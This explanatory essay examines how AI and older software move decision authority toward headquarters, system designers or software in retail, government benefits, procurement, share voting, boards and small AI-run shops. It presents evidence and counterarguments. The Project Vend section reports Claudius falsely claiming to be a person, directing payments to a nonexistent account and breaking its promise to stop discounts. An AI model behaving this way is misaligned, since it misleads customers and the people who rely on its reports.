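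Their clearest examples come from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, used a program designed at headquarters to set each shop's tasks through the day, including when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said that a shop manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its computers were producing restocking orders for each store. Staff at headquarters, not store managers, chose what each store would sell.

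Over the same decades, large firms gained a much larger share of American retailing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Their slides credit these figures to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns for independent businesses. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The two economists also cite research that links heavy spending on information technology to larger firms, though the firms grew mostly in sales rather than staff.

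Nearly all of this happened before advanced AI existed. It shows that older computers and networks could help a headquarters take over local decisions, which makes the argument about AI more plausible. But the figures on market share are correlations. Large retailers can afford more technology, so their size may be a cause of their technology use as well as a result, and mergers or cheap imports could also have helped the big chains. The model depends on ownership affecting managers' effort, but Walmart owned its stores both before and after it installed the satellite links, so its history provides little evidence about that effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

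### Why AI might spread decisions out

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, the economist Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise power but thinks it could also decentralise it. He points out that headquarters has its own local knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down. In a franchise, the expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. If AI makes expertise transferable, much of it could spread beyond headquarters, and the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can move this way, but they expect coordination to favour the centre wherever cafés depend heavily on one another.

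In their model, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher *α* because she can do more without headquarters. If *α* rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in the chain of 100 cafés, central ownership would require a coordination gain of 1.8 rather than 1.2, even if headquarters could process every café. AI therefore raises both sides of the comparison, and we can't tell from the theory alone which rises faster.

Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. He cites a field experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new products. In the model, headquarters must own the cafés to coordinate them. This is a serious gap, because coordination does not always require ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still decide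 what to sell. But a marketplace that can change its fees or search rankings has some real authority over its sellers' businesses, even though the sellers keep the formal right to run them.

All of this depends on wide access to AI, which Goldfarb thinks is likely. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. He adds that access will stay wide only if several suppliers keep competing, and that wide access to powerful tools could also help people who want to carry out cyberattacks.

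Both sides cite the prediction of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that one person with AI will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could be radical decentralisation. The effect would depend on how many such companies there were. A single one that replaced a thousand shops would centralise decisions, whereas a thousand competing in one industry would spread its decisions among a thousand people.

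### New firms and access to AI

Recent studies of new firms give Goldfarb some support. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used records of more than 12 million Chinese firms registered between 2021 and 2024 to compare small areas of the same city with and without AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, the areas with AI patents gained about 51,000 extra new firms a quarter, some 6 per cent of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large firms started up. Comparing areas within one city rules out many other explanations, but the areas with AI patents may have benefited from wider enthusiasm for AI as well as from the tools.

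A surge in new firms need not take much business away from large ones. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. Launches rose by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90 per cent more than launches by teams. But many of the solo founders never updated their product, and teams took a growing share of the highest rankings. AI seems to have made it much easier to start a business without making it equally easy to build a successful one. Neither study measured whether markets became more or less concentrated.

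Large companies have also been quick to buy AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and its academic partners, linked records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to the financial accounts of American public companies. The buyers were larger and more valuable than other public companies and spent more on research. This doesn't show that AI made them large, and some of the other companies may use a rival's product.

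Chatterji and colleagues found that junior employees sent many more messages than senior ones in firms that bought ChatGPT. But Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used surveys of more than 30,000 American employees and found that by early 2026 just over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among staff who manage nobody. The two results are compatible because Chatterji and colleagues counted messages from people who already used ChatGPT, while Makridis measured what share of each group used AI often. In either case, access has spread well beyond headquarters, but a junior analyst who drafts reports with ChatGPT has not necessarily gained any authority to make decisions.

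### What has happened to managers' discretion

The most direct evidence on managers' authority concerns an older technology, predictive analytics, which uses statistics to forecast such things as demand and defects. Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied its use with census data on more than 25,000 American factories in 2010 and 2015. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* reports that managers had less authority over hiring, pay, prices, advertising and large purchases in factories that used more predictive analytics. Labro's explanation, which is close to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, is that the data give headquarters a substitute for what the factory manager knows. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, the census working paper on the research, reports that headquarters also decided which data the factories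 would collect. These are associations, and a company that already wanted more central control might have bought the software for that purpose.

Other software has been linked to the opposite change. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* covers tools that teams use to share and track their work. Firms that adopted them hired fewer managers relative to other employees, and more often wanted managers who could work in decentralised settings. The most likely reason is that teams with these tools needed less supervision. Digital technology can provide forecasts for headquarters or task lists that teams run themselves, so the effect of AI may depend on which kind of use firms choose.

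Research on AI itself has mostly measured the shape of firms. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the management structure of 3,454 American public companies from the online résumés of 18.1 million employees. The average company had six layers, and companies removed layers after adopting AI. A count of layers can't show whether power was centralised, because when a layer of regional managers disappears, their decisions may go up to headquarters or down to local managers. Some firms may also not become steadily flatter. In the theoretical model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), each expert at first supports fewer staff as AI improves, partly because less-skilled recruits with AI may refer more problems upward. Experts support more staff only later, as AI improves further. A better test of centralisation would record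 who sets prices, hires staff and approves spending in the same firms before and after they adopt current AI systems.

People at headquarters may also be limited in how much they can take on. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager who spends part of her time on each person she supervises. If each takes up 10 per cent of her time, she can supervise ten. AI can shorten the routine part of this work, such as reading progress reports, but decisions that are hard to reverse still need her attention. If those take up 2 per cent of her time for each person, she can never supervise more than fifty, however good the AI becomes. Farach assumes this minimum exists but has not measured it. If it does exist, it also limits *K* for a headquarters whose executives settle every important question themselves. They could exceed the limit by letting AI settle those questions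 too. The café managers' decisions would then pass to a system that headquarters owns but whose choices nobody there has time to review.

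## How ministers and officials hand decisions to AI

A government decision usually involves several people before it affects anyone. For disability pay, officials gather facts about disability and its costs, advisers suggest to a minister who should qualify, and lawyers draft the rule. A caseworker then applies the rule to the warehouse worker with the back injury, and a tribunal hears his appeal if she turns him down. Governments have begun to use AI at all five stages. A person usually keeps the formal authority, but the software may have largely determined the decision before that person looks at it.

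### From caseworkers to system designers

Officials were losing decisions to software long before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in the Netherlands. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet people and judge each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they still handle cases, but a program leads them through fixed questions and often works out the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program settles ordinary cases, and the staff maintain it, answer the public's questions and deal with exceptions. The paper's examples are student grants and traffic fines. A camera photographs a speeding car, software finds the owner from the number plate, and the fine goes out without a police officer judging the case.

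When a program decides cases, its designer interprets the law instead of a caseworker. Suppose a law grants disability pay to anyone who cannot reasonably be expected to work. A caseworker can consider a warehouse worker's age, his pain and the jobs in his town. A designer has to turn "reasonably" into something a program can test, such as whether he can sit for thirty minutes, a threshold Parliament never voted on. A harsh caseworker affects a few hundred people a year, and her colleague may be kinder, but a harsh threshold affects every claimant in the country. But a program also treats like cases alike and can't take a bribe. Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers were in effect making law without the checks that apply to legislators, and they wanted outsiders to be able to examine the rules inside these systems.

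Newer AI makes this harder. The designer of an older system wrote the thirty-minute rule and could show it to a judge. If a system learns from thousands of past decisions, its designer chooses the data and the goal but may not know what threshold the system ends up using. Governments also buy many of these models from companies, so people outside government make some of these choices.

### Facts and advice

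A finance minister can't read every department's spending bid in full, so whoever summarises the bids has some authority over the result. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup* that the British government used AI to analyse departments' bids for the June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for schools, hospitals and much else. Dunn's account drew on dozens of interviews, mostly with anonymous sources.

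Dunn concludes that software from abroad now helps to decide what the British government spends. He may be right, but his account doesn't establish how much the software's analysis affected the decisions. If the software only checked the sums, ministers gave up very little control. If it ranked the bids by value for money and ministers argued only about those in the middle, its ranking determined which bids were funded at the top and rejected at the bottom. Cabinet ministers who hadn't seen the ranking couldn't contest it, although they could still fight over the final budgets, as they do in every spending round.

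A better-documented American case shows how a shortlist can shape a decision. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, reading only about the first 10,000 characters of each. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts.

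The department maintained that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, and the tool's programmer said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. So officials had the authority to decide and probably used it. But a reviewer who works from the software's list can only spare contracts on it, not find wasteful ones that the software missed, and she starts each review assuming that the contract needs defending.

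### Drafting laws

Dunn also reports, citing officials who work on AI in government, that an act of the British parliament includes text written by a language model. The officials chose not to announce this. Dunn names neither the act nor the clause, so nobody outside can check the claim or judge how much of the law the model wrote. His statement that AI is already writing British laws could therefore refer to anything from a single routine sentence to a whole policy.

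Ministers proposed the bill and parliament passed it, so both kept their formal authority. Members could have objected to any clause, but they had no way of knowing which one to read with extra care. Something similar happened in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023, when a councillor asked ChatGPT to write a local law about stolen water meters. He told his colleagues only after they had voted for it unanimously. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls it the first law written entirely by AI.

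Neither case proves that anyone lost control, since human lawyers have always drafted laws that legislators barely read. But a draft sets the default. If a model writes that people have 14 days to appeal against losing a benefit, the limit will probably stay at 14 days unless somebody asks for 30. A careful minister will notice the choices she already cares about, but the model's habits will determine more of the other choices. These habits could become widespread, because many legislators use the same few models. Schneier and Sanders report that a fifth of staff in American state legislatures were using AI by the end of 2024, and another two-fifths were considering it.

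### Deciding single cases

The most ambitious plan to let AI settle individual cases comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which goes well beyond advising officials. The government will also assess ministers and heads of agencies on how quickly they make the change.

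Much of the progress so far has been preparation. In May, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. Each ministry must form a team under its minister that sets its own targets and measures. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reports that the minister in charge announced a new phase in June at a workshop for 600 staff. Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026) describes another launch in August, under the principle "human leads, AI enables". That principle is hard to reconcile with autonomous decision-making, and the government has not explained which will apply when an agent would refuse someone a visa.

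The 50 per cent target also leaves open which services a ministry automates. A ministry with a hundred services could meet it by automating the fifty simplest, such as changes of address and copies of certificates, and leaving every contested case to officials. It could also automate fifty services used to decide who may live in the country. Ministers who want a good assessment have a reason to automate quickly, but the announcements in April and May included no similar reward for catching an agent's mistakes.

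The president and the prime minister decided to adopt the plan. The country's parliament is largely advisory, so it could not easily have stopped them. In an opinion article, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who formerly held senior posts at UNESCO and in the Slovenian government, call the plan reckless. They give the invented example of a widow whose pension stops because two databases disagree. The example bears on a policy that the Cabinet approved along with the plan and that makes digital records the official source of core data about people. If the record is wrong, the widow needs an official who is allowed to accept her account instead. The Cabinet has at least begun work on one safeguard, a law on AI in health care that is meant to cover liability and patients' rights.

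American agencies have no single plan like this, but they have been automating work while losing staff. When the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year, roughly the work of 500 full-time employees, it had already cut nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. Most of the automated work may be form-filling, which would transfer little authority. But the cuts leave fewer people to check what the software produces, and make it less likely that an official knows enough to disagree with it.

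In health care, AI has moved closer to the decision itself. Private insurers provide Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, to about thirty million people, and Schneier and Sanders note that these insurers widely use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment. In late 2025 the agency that runs Medicare began a programme that pays companies for using AI to turn down wasteful treatments quickly. Critics call this payment a bounty on denying care. A licensed clinician must make each final refusal, and patients and doctors can appeal, but the clinician works for a company that gains when requests are refused. Schneier and Sanders note that the agency could have used the same technology to speed up approvals. Officials still chose the goal, through the payment rule, but handed over much of the judgement about individual patients.

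### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving AI an official title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a computer-generated woman called Diella as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as an assistant that guided people to the right service on the government's website. Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale* described the plan at the time, under which AI would handle 95 per cent of procurement and an official would only sign at the end.

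Diella is not legally a minister. DW reported that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Nobody could vote Diella out or sue it, but parliament and the courts could in principle hold Rama accountable for what it did. The use of AI in tenders has a firmer legal basis. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow it, according to a speaker at an event described by the European Movement in Albania. Even so, Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, argues that the government's ambitions have outpaced its legal and technical preparations.

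According to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), Diella was still a chatbot in February 2026, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice the government had used for Diella was suing for €1 million because she had agreed only to the website assistant. Even an incorruptible program can do little about people who rig the contract for it. A court had ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella, in an investigation into suspected corruption in the agency's own tenders.

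In March, Rama set 2027 as the date for finishing the move to AI procurement, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). In November he announced that work on the new system was about to begin. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that businesses would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also introduced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders could check the whole process by hand. No public evidence shows that either system has awarded a contract.

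One way to tell a symbolic appointment from a real transfer of authority is to ask whether a different answer from the software would change the outcome. If Diella's output had favored another road builder in 2026, that builder would apparently have gained nothing. By this test, the tool that flagged veterans' contracts had more authority than Diella did as a minister. The real transfer of authority in Albanian procurement has been between people. Rama says that ministries no longer run tenders, and a central purchasing office has taken over many of them.

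The new system could change this even if officials keep the last word. In remarks published by the Albanian Government, the speaker promises that a human commission will still make the final decision, based on all the information Diella provides. But the commission will have real authority only over tenders in which its members open the original bids, just as the transport minister has real authority only over those of her subordinate's proposals that she can study. One of the main benefits the government promises is that members will save time because they won't need to open the original bids.

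### Appeal and the Robodebt scheme

An appeal is the last chance to correct a decision, and it works only if people can find out what went wrong. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses' judgement with algorithms that set how much home care disabled people received. Some people lost between 20 and 50 per cent of their care. Courts eventually stopped the states from using the systems, but in Arkansas, the two write, even the algorithm's creators could not fully explain it. Judges have also begun to consult AI. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, has asked language models about the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, and Schneier and Sanders note that judges may have no duty to disclose such use. If the caseworker and the judge both relied on the same company's model, an appeal might repeat the first mistake.

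Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly appeals can fail even when the calculation is easy to understand. The scheme used simple income averaging, not AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's annual income in tax records with the welfare they had received. It divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and assumed they had earned that amount in each.

Suppose a man is unemployed and on benefits for the first half of the year, then earns A$26,000 in the second half. He earned nothing in the 13 fortnights when he received benefits, so he owes nothing. But averaging his income over the year makes it look as though he earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (these rates are invented), the scheme calculates that he was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills him A$5,525, and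 he has to prove that he doesn't owe it, perhaps with payslips from an employer that has since closed.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

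Ministers and senior officials made the key decision in Robodebt, which was to accept averaged income as proof of a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this would be unlawful unless the law changed. Some people who objected to their bills won at a tribunal, but each ruling applied only to that case. The department didn't appeal its losses to a higher court, where another loss would have ended the scheme. The scheme continued until a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. Because the system was automated, it repeated the mistake across many people's cases, whereas a caseworker making it by hand would have harmed only the people in her own files.

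AI could have prevented some of this, because a language model that could read payslips and bank statements would have detected that the man had no income in the first half of the year. It would not have changed the scheme's aim of saving money or the decision to make people disprove their debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the system had used applicants' nationality unlawfully. The tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

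Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families in 2021. The government resigned over the scandal that year, but the harm had begun much earlier, and people caused more of it than their summary suggests. The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), described investigators who treated whole groups of parents as suspects, and a strict reading of the law under which a family could lose its entire benefit over a small error. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own €300 share of the childcare bill might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. More than 2,000 children from affected families went into care, though this count doesn't show how many would have done so anyway.

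The algorithm affected who came under suspicion, and people and the law decided what happened next. An official's review should in theory have protected the innocent, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials received no explanation for a high score. An official who knows only that something is supposed to be wrong looks for a problem. If she finds a missing receipt, the score seems correct, even though she might have found one in any family's file.

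### Whether officials correct wrong advice

Keeping a person in charge protects people only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Many researchers fear automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this with three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction to help them make a hypothetical decision about employing teachers, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but participants followed either kind of advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a teacher's ethnic group.

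The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. Again they did not favour the algorithm over the expert, and this time the effect of stereotypes did not appear. The two researchers suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so they would not have detected automation bias in officials who accepted bad advice from both equally.

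Officials seem to resist advice that conflicts with their own view. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system. The officers trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the AI's reasoning made no difference to their trust. This resistance is a useful check when the software is wrong and the officer is right, but not when both make the same mistake, as they might if the software learned from officers' past decisions.

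The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a computer's estimate of the risk when they decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Dutch tax officials, these workers had the caller's own account and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own view.

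Officials with little time or information may rarely overrule a program's decisions. From 2014 Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group. If the program was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the clerks corrected less than a fifth of its errors, though the low rate could also mean that the program was nearly always right. Panoptykon found that clerks were short of time and worried about how their supervisors would react. A clerk can blame the program for a wrong decision unless she overruled it, in which case she has to justify herself.

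## How investors and company boards hand decisions to AI

When a pension fund buys shares in a supermarket chain, people or programs make four kinds of decision. They choose the chain over other investments, decide how to split and time the orders, and vote the fund's shares for or against the chain's directors once a year. The fourth kind falls to the directors and their managers, who decide what to stock, whom to hire and whether to buy a rival. Software already settles most of the details of placing orders and, in some funds, also chooses the shares. In shareholder votes and boardrooms it mostly advises, and the best-documented businesses run by an AI system are small experiments.

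### Executing trades

If a pension fund tried to buy a million shares at once, the price would jump, so it uses a program that buys them in small pieces over several hours. A person decides what to buy, how much and the highest acceptable price, and the program decides when to place each order, on which exchange and at what price. The seller is often a program too. By common estimates, high-frequency firms, which may hold a share for less than a second, account for roughly half of American share trading. Nobody could approve these trades one by one, so people oversee the programs by setting limits in advance and keeping a switch that stops them.

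A badly chosen instruction to a trading program helped to cause a market crash on 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by American regulators, an asset manager used the program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The instruction was to keep sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms increased that volume by selling contracts back and forth to one another, so the program sold faster. Prices fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and recovered after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

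Two years later Knight Capital, an American broker, installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent out millions of unwanted orders, and the company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its directors had full authority to stop the trading, but the loss had nearly ruined the company before anyone managed to.

### Choosing investments

In a quantitative fund, people choose the goal, the data and the limits on risk, and a statistical model picks the investments. The most successful such fund is probably Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts its average return between 1988 and 2018 at 66 per cent a year before fees. Software can evidently choose investments very well, but Medallion's methods work less well with more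 money, so Renaissance closed the fund to outsiders and pays out its profits to keep it small.

Funds that anyone can buy have done much worse. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in 2017 and used IBM's Watson system to pick American shares, fell well behind the S&P 500 over its first five years. *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) found that such funds did not beat the market but did beat similar funds with human managers, partly because they spent less on trading. This is only modest evidence of AI's ability, because an ordinary index fund, which buys every share in an index by a fixed rule, also beats most human managers over long periods.

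Language models can read company reports and news in addition to prices, so researchers have tested whether they invest better. Testing them on past data is difficult because a model's training text from 2024 may report that a company's shares soared in 2023. Studies have also tended to cover a few well-known shares over short periods. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li and colleagues tested published strategies on more shares over a longer period, and most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies took too little risk when markets rose and too much when they fell.

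A test with real money avoids the problem of past data. In late 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks, with the same instructions and market data. Alibaba's Qwen gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model made a small profit. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half. The ranking may be mostly luck, because each model ran only once, in a volatile market and with borrowed money, which magnified gains and losses. Models have improved since both tests, but a newer model would need a long record to show it can beat the market.

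### Voting shares

Large asset managers hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study every question those companies put to a vote. Many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, decided to stop using proxy advisers for American votes, according to an internal memo reported in Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It is replacing them with an AI platform called Proxy IQ. According to Private Banker International, the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, produces recommendations for portfolio managers and handles the votes.

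The portfolio managers still have the final decision, but their real authority depends on how many recommendations they check. Suppose each of the 3,000 meetings has ten questions, and the managers study only the 1,500 most contested questions. If they accept the software's recommendation on the rest, Proxy IQ effectively determines 95 per cent of JPMorgan's votes. The two outside proxy advisers it replaced may have had similar influence. JPMorgan has probably gained control by switching to software that it can alter itself, but the savers whose money it invests have no more say than before.

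JPMorgan's reasons were partly political. Banking Dive notes that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had complained of the advisers' "undue influence", and that the Trump administration and Republican state officials had attacked the advisers' policies on diversity and the environment. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, points out that the change came days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate the advisers. So the decision isn't good evidence that AI votes better. There may also be no neutral measure of a better vote, since one client may want the highest profit this year while another cares more about a company's emissions.

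### An AI member of the board

Kazakhstan has given an AI system a seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds its national companies. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent board member with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model to analyse the fund's documents, including the board's decisions since 2008.

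SKAI has one vote on a board of eight, which decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. If a proposal needs five votes, SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other seven members split four to three in favour. If every member voted by tossing a coin, the other seven would split that way in 35 of 128 possible combinations, so SKAI would have about a 27 per cent chance of deciding the result, the same as any other member.

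Real board members don't vote at random. In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI had taken part in six meetings and, like the other members, had voted in favour on practically every question, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). If the others were unanimous, SKAI could have voted against every proposal without changing a decision. Its vote has so far been almost entirely symbolic, by the same test that showed how little authority Albania's virtual minister had.

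SKAI's written opinions could matter more, because it produces one on every question and a director who hasn't studied the papers may rely on that opinion. Whoever writes the system's instructions could then influence the board without having a seat on it. The analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana, a news agency covering Central Asia, that outsiders will never learn the wording of those instructions. The fund is also introducing AI assistants at the companies it owns. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70 per cent of decisions "with AI support" within two years, a phrase that could cover anything from checking a spreadsheet to choosing a supplier.

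SKAI's seat may also be unlawful. Kazakhstan's financial regulator has said that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the company. An association of minority shareholders published the regulator's reply in January 2026, and TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes it. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) had already pointed out that the law forbids directors to delegate their duties, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballots when the board votes without meeting. Because the board can approve bond issues and large acquisitions, he advised investors to consider asking for a written promise of compensation in case a court overturned a decision. The fund still kept SKAI on the board, which had "eight people" including SKAI in May 2026, according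 to KASE's stock-exchange notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026).

### Running a small business

AI systems have had far more freedom in small shops. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

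Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told some customers to send money to an account that did not exist. It gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For two days it described itself as a person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer.

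A second phase later in 2025 went better. Anthropic switched to newer models and added tools, including a browser for comparing suppliers and a display of what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business expanded to New York and London. The tools and procedures contributed to the improvement along with the newer models, and the customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

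Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both systems were ready to make a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee told them a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. People still had to make deliveries, approve purchases and get the systems out of bad deals.

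The improvement did not hold up with less friendly customers. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked a similar vending machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Models had done better in simulations. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, the best model turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while a human tester reached about $840. But even the best models had some runs in which the business collapsed, and the simulated customers did not try to trick them.

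In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a public shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent named Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, interviewed applicants and planned the shifts. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and had spent about the same amount on the AI alone. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

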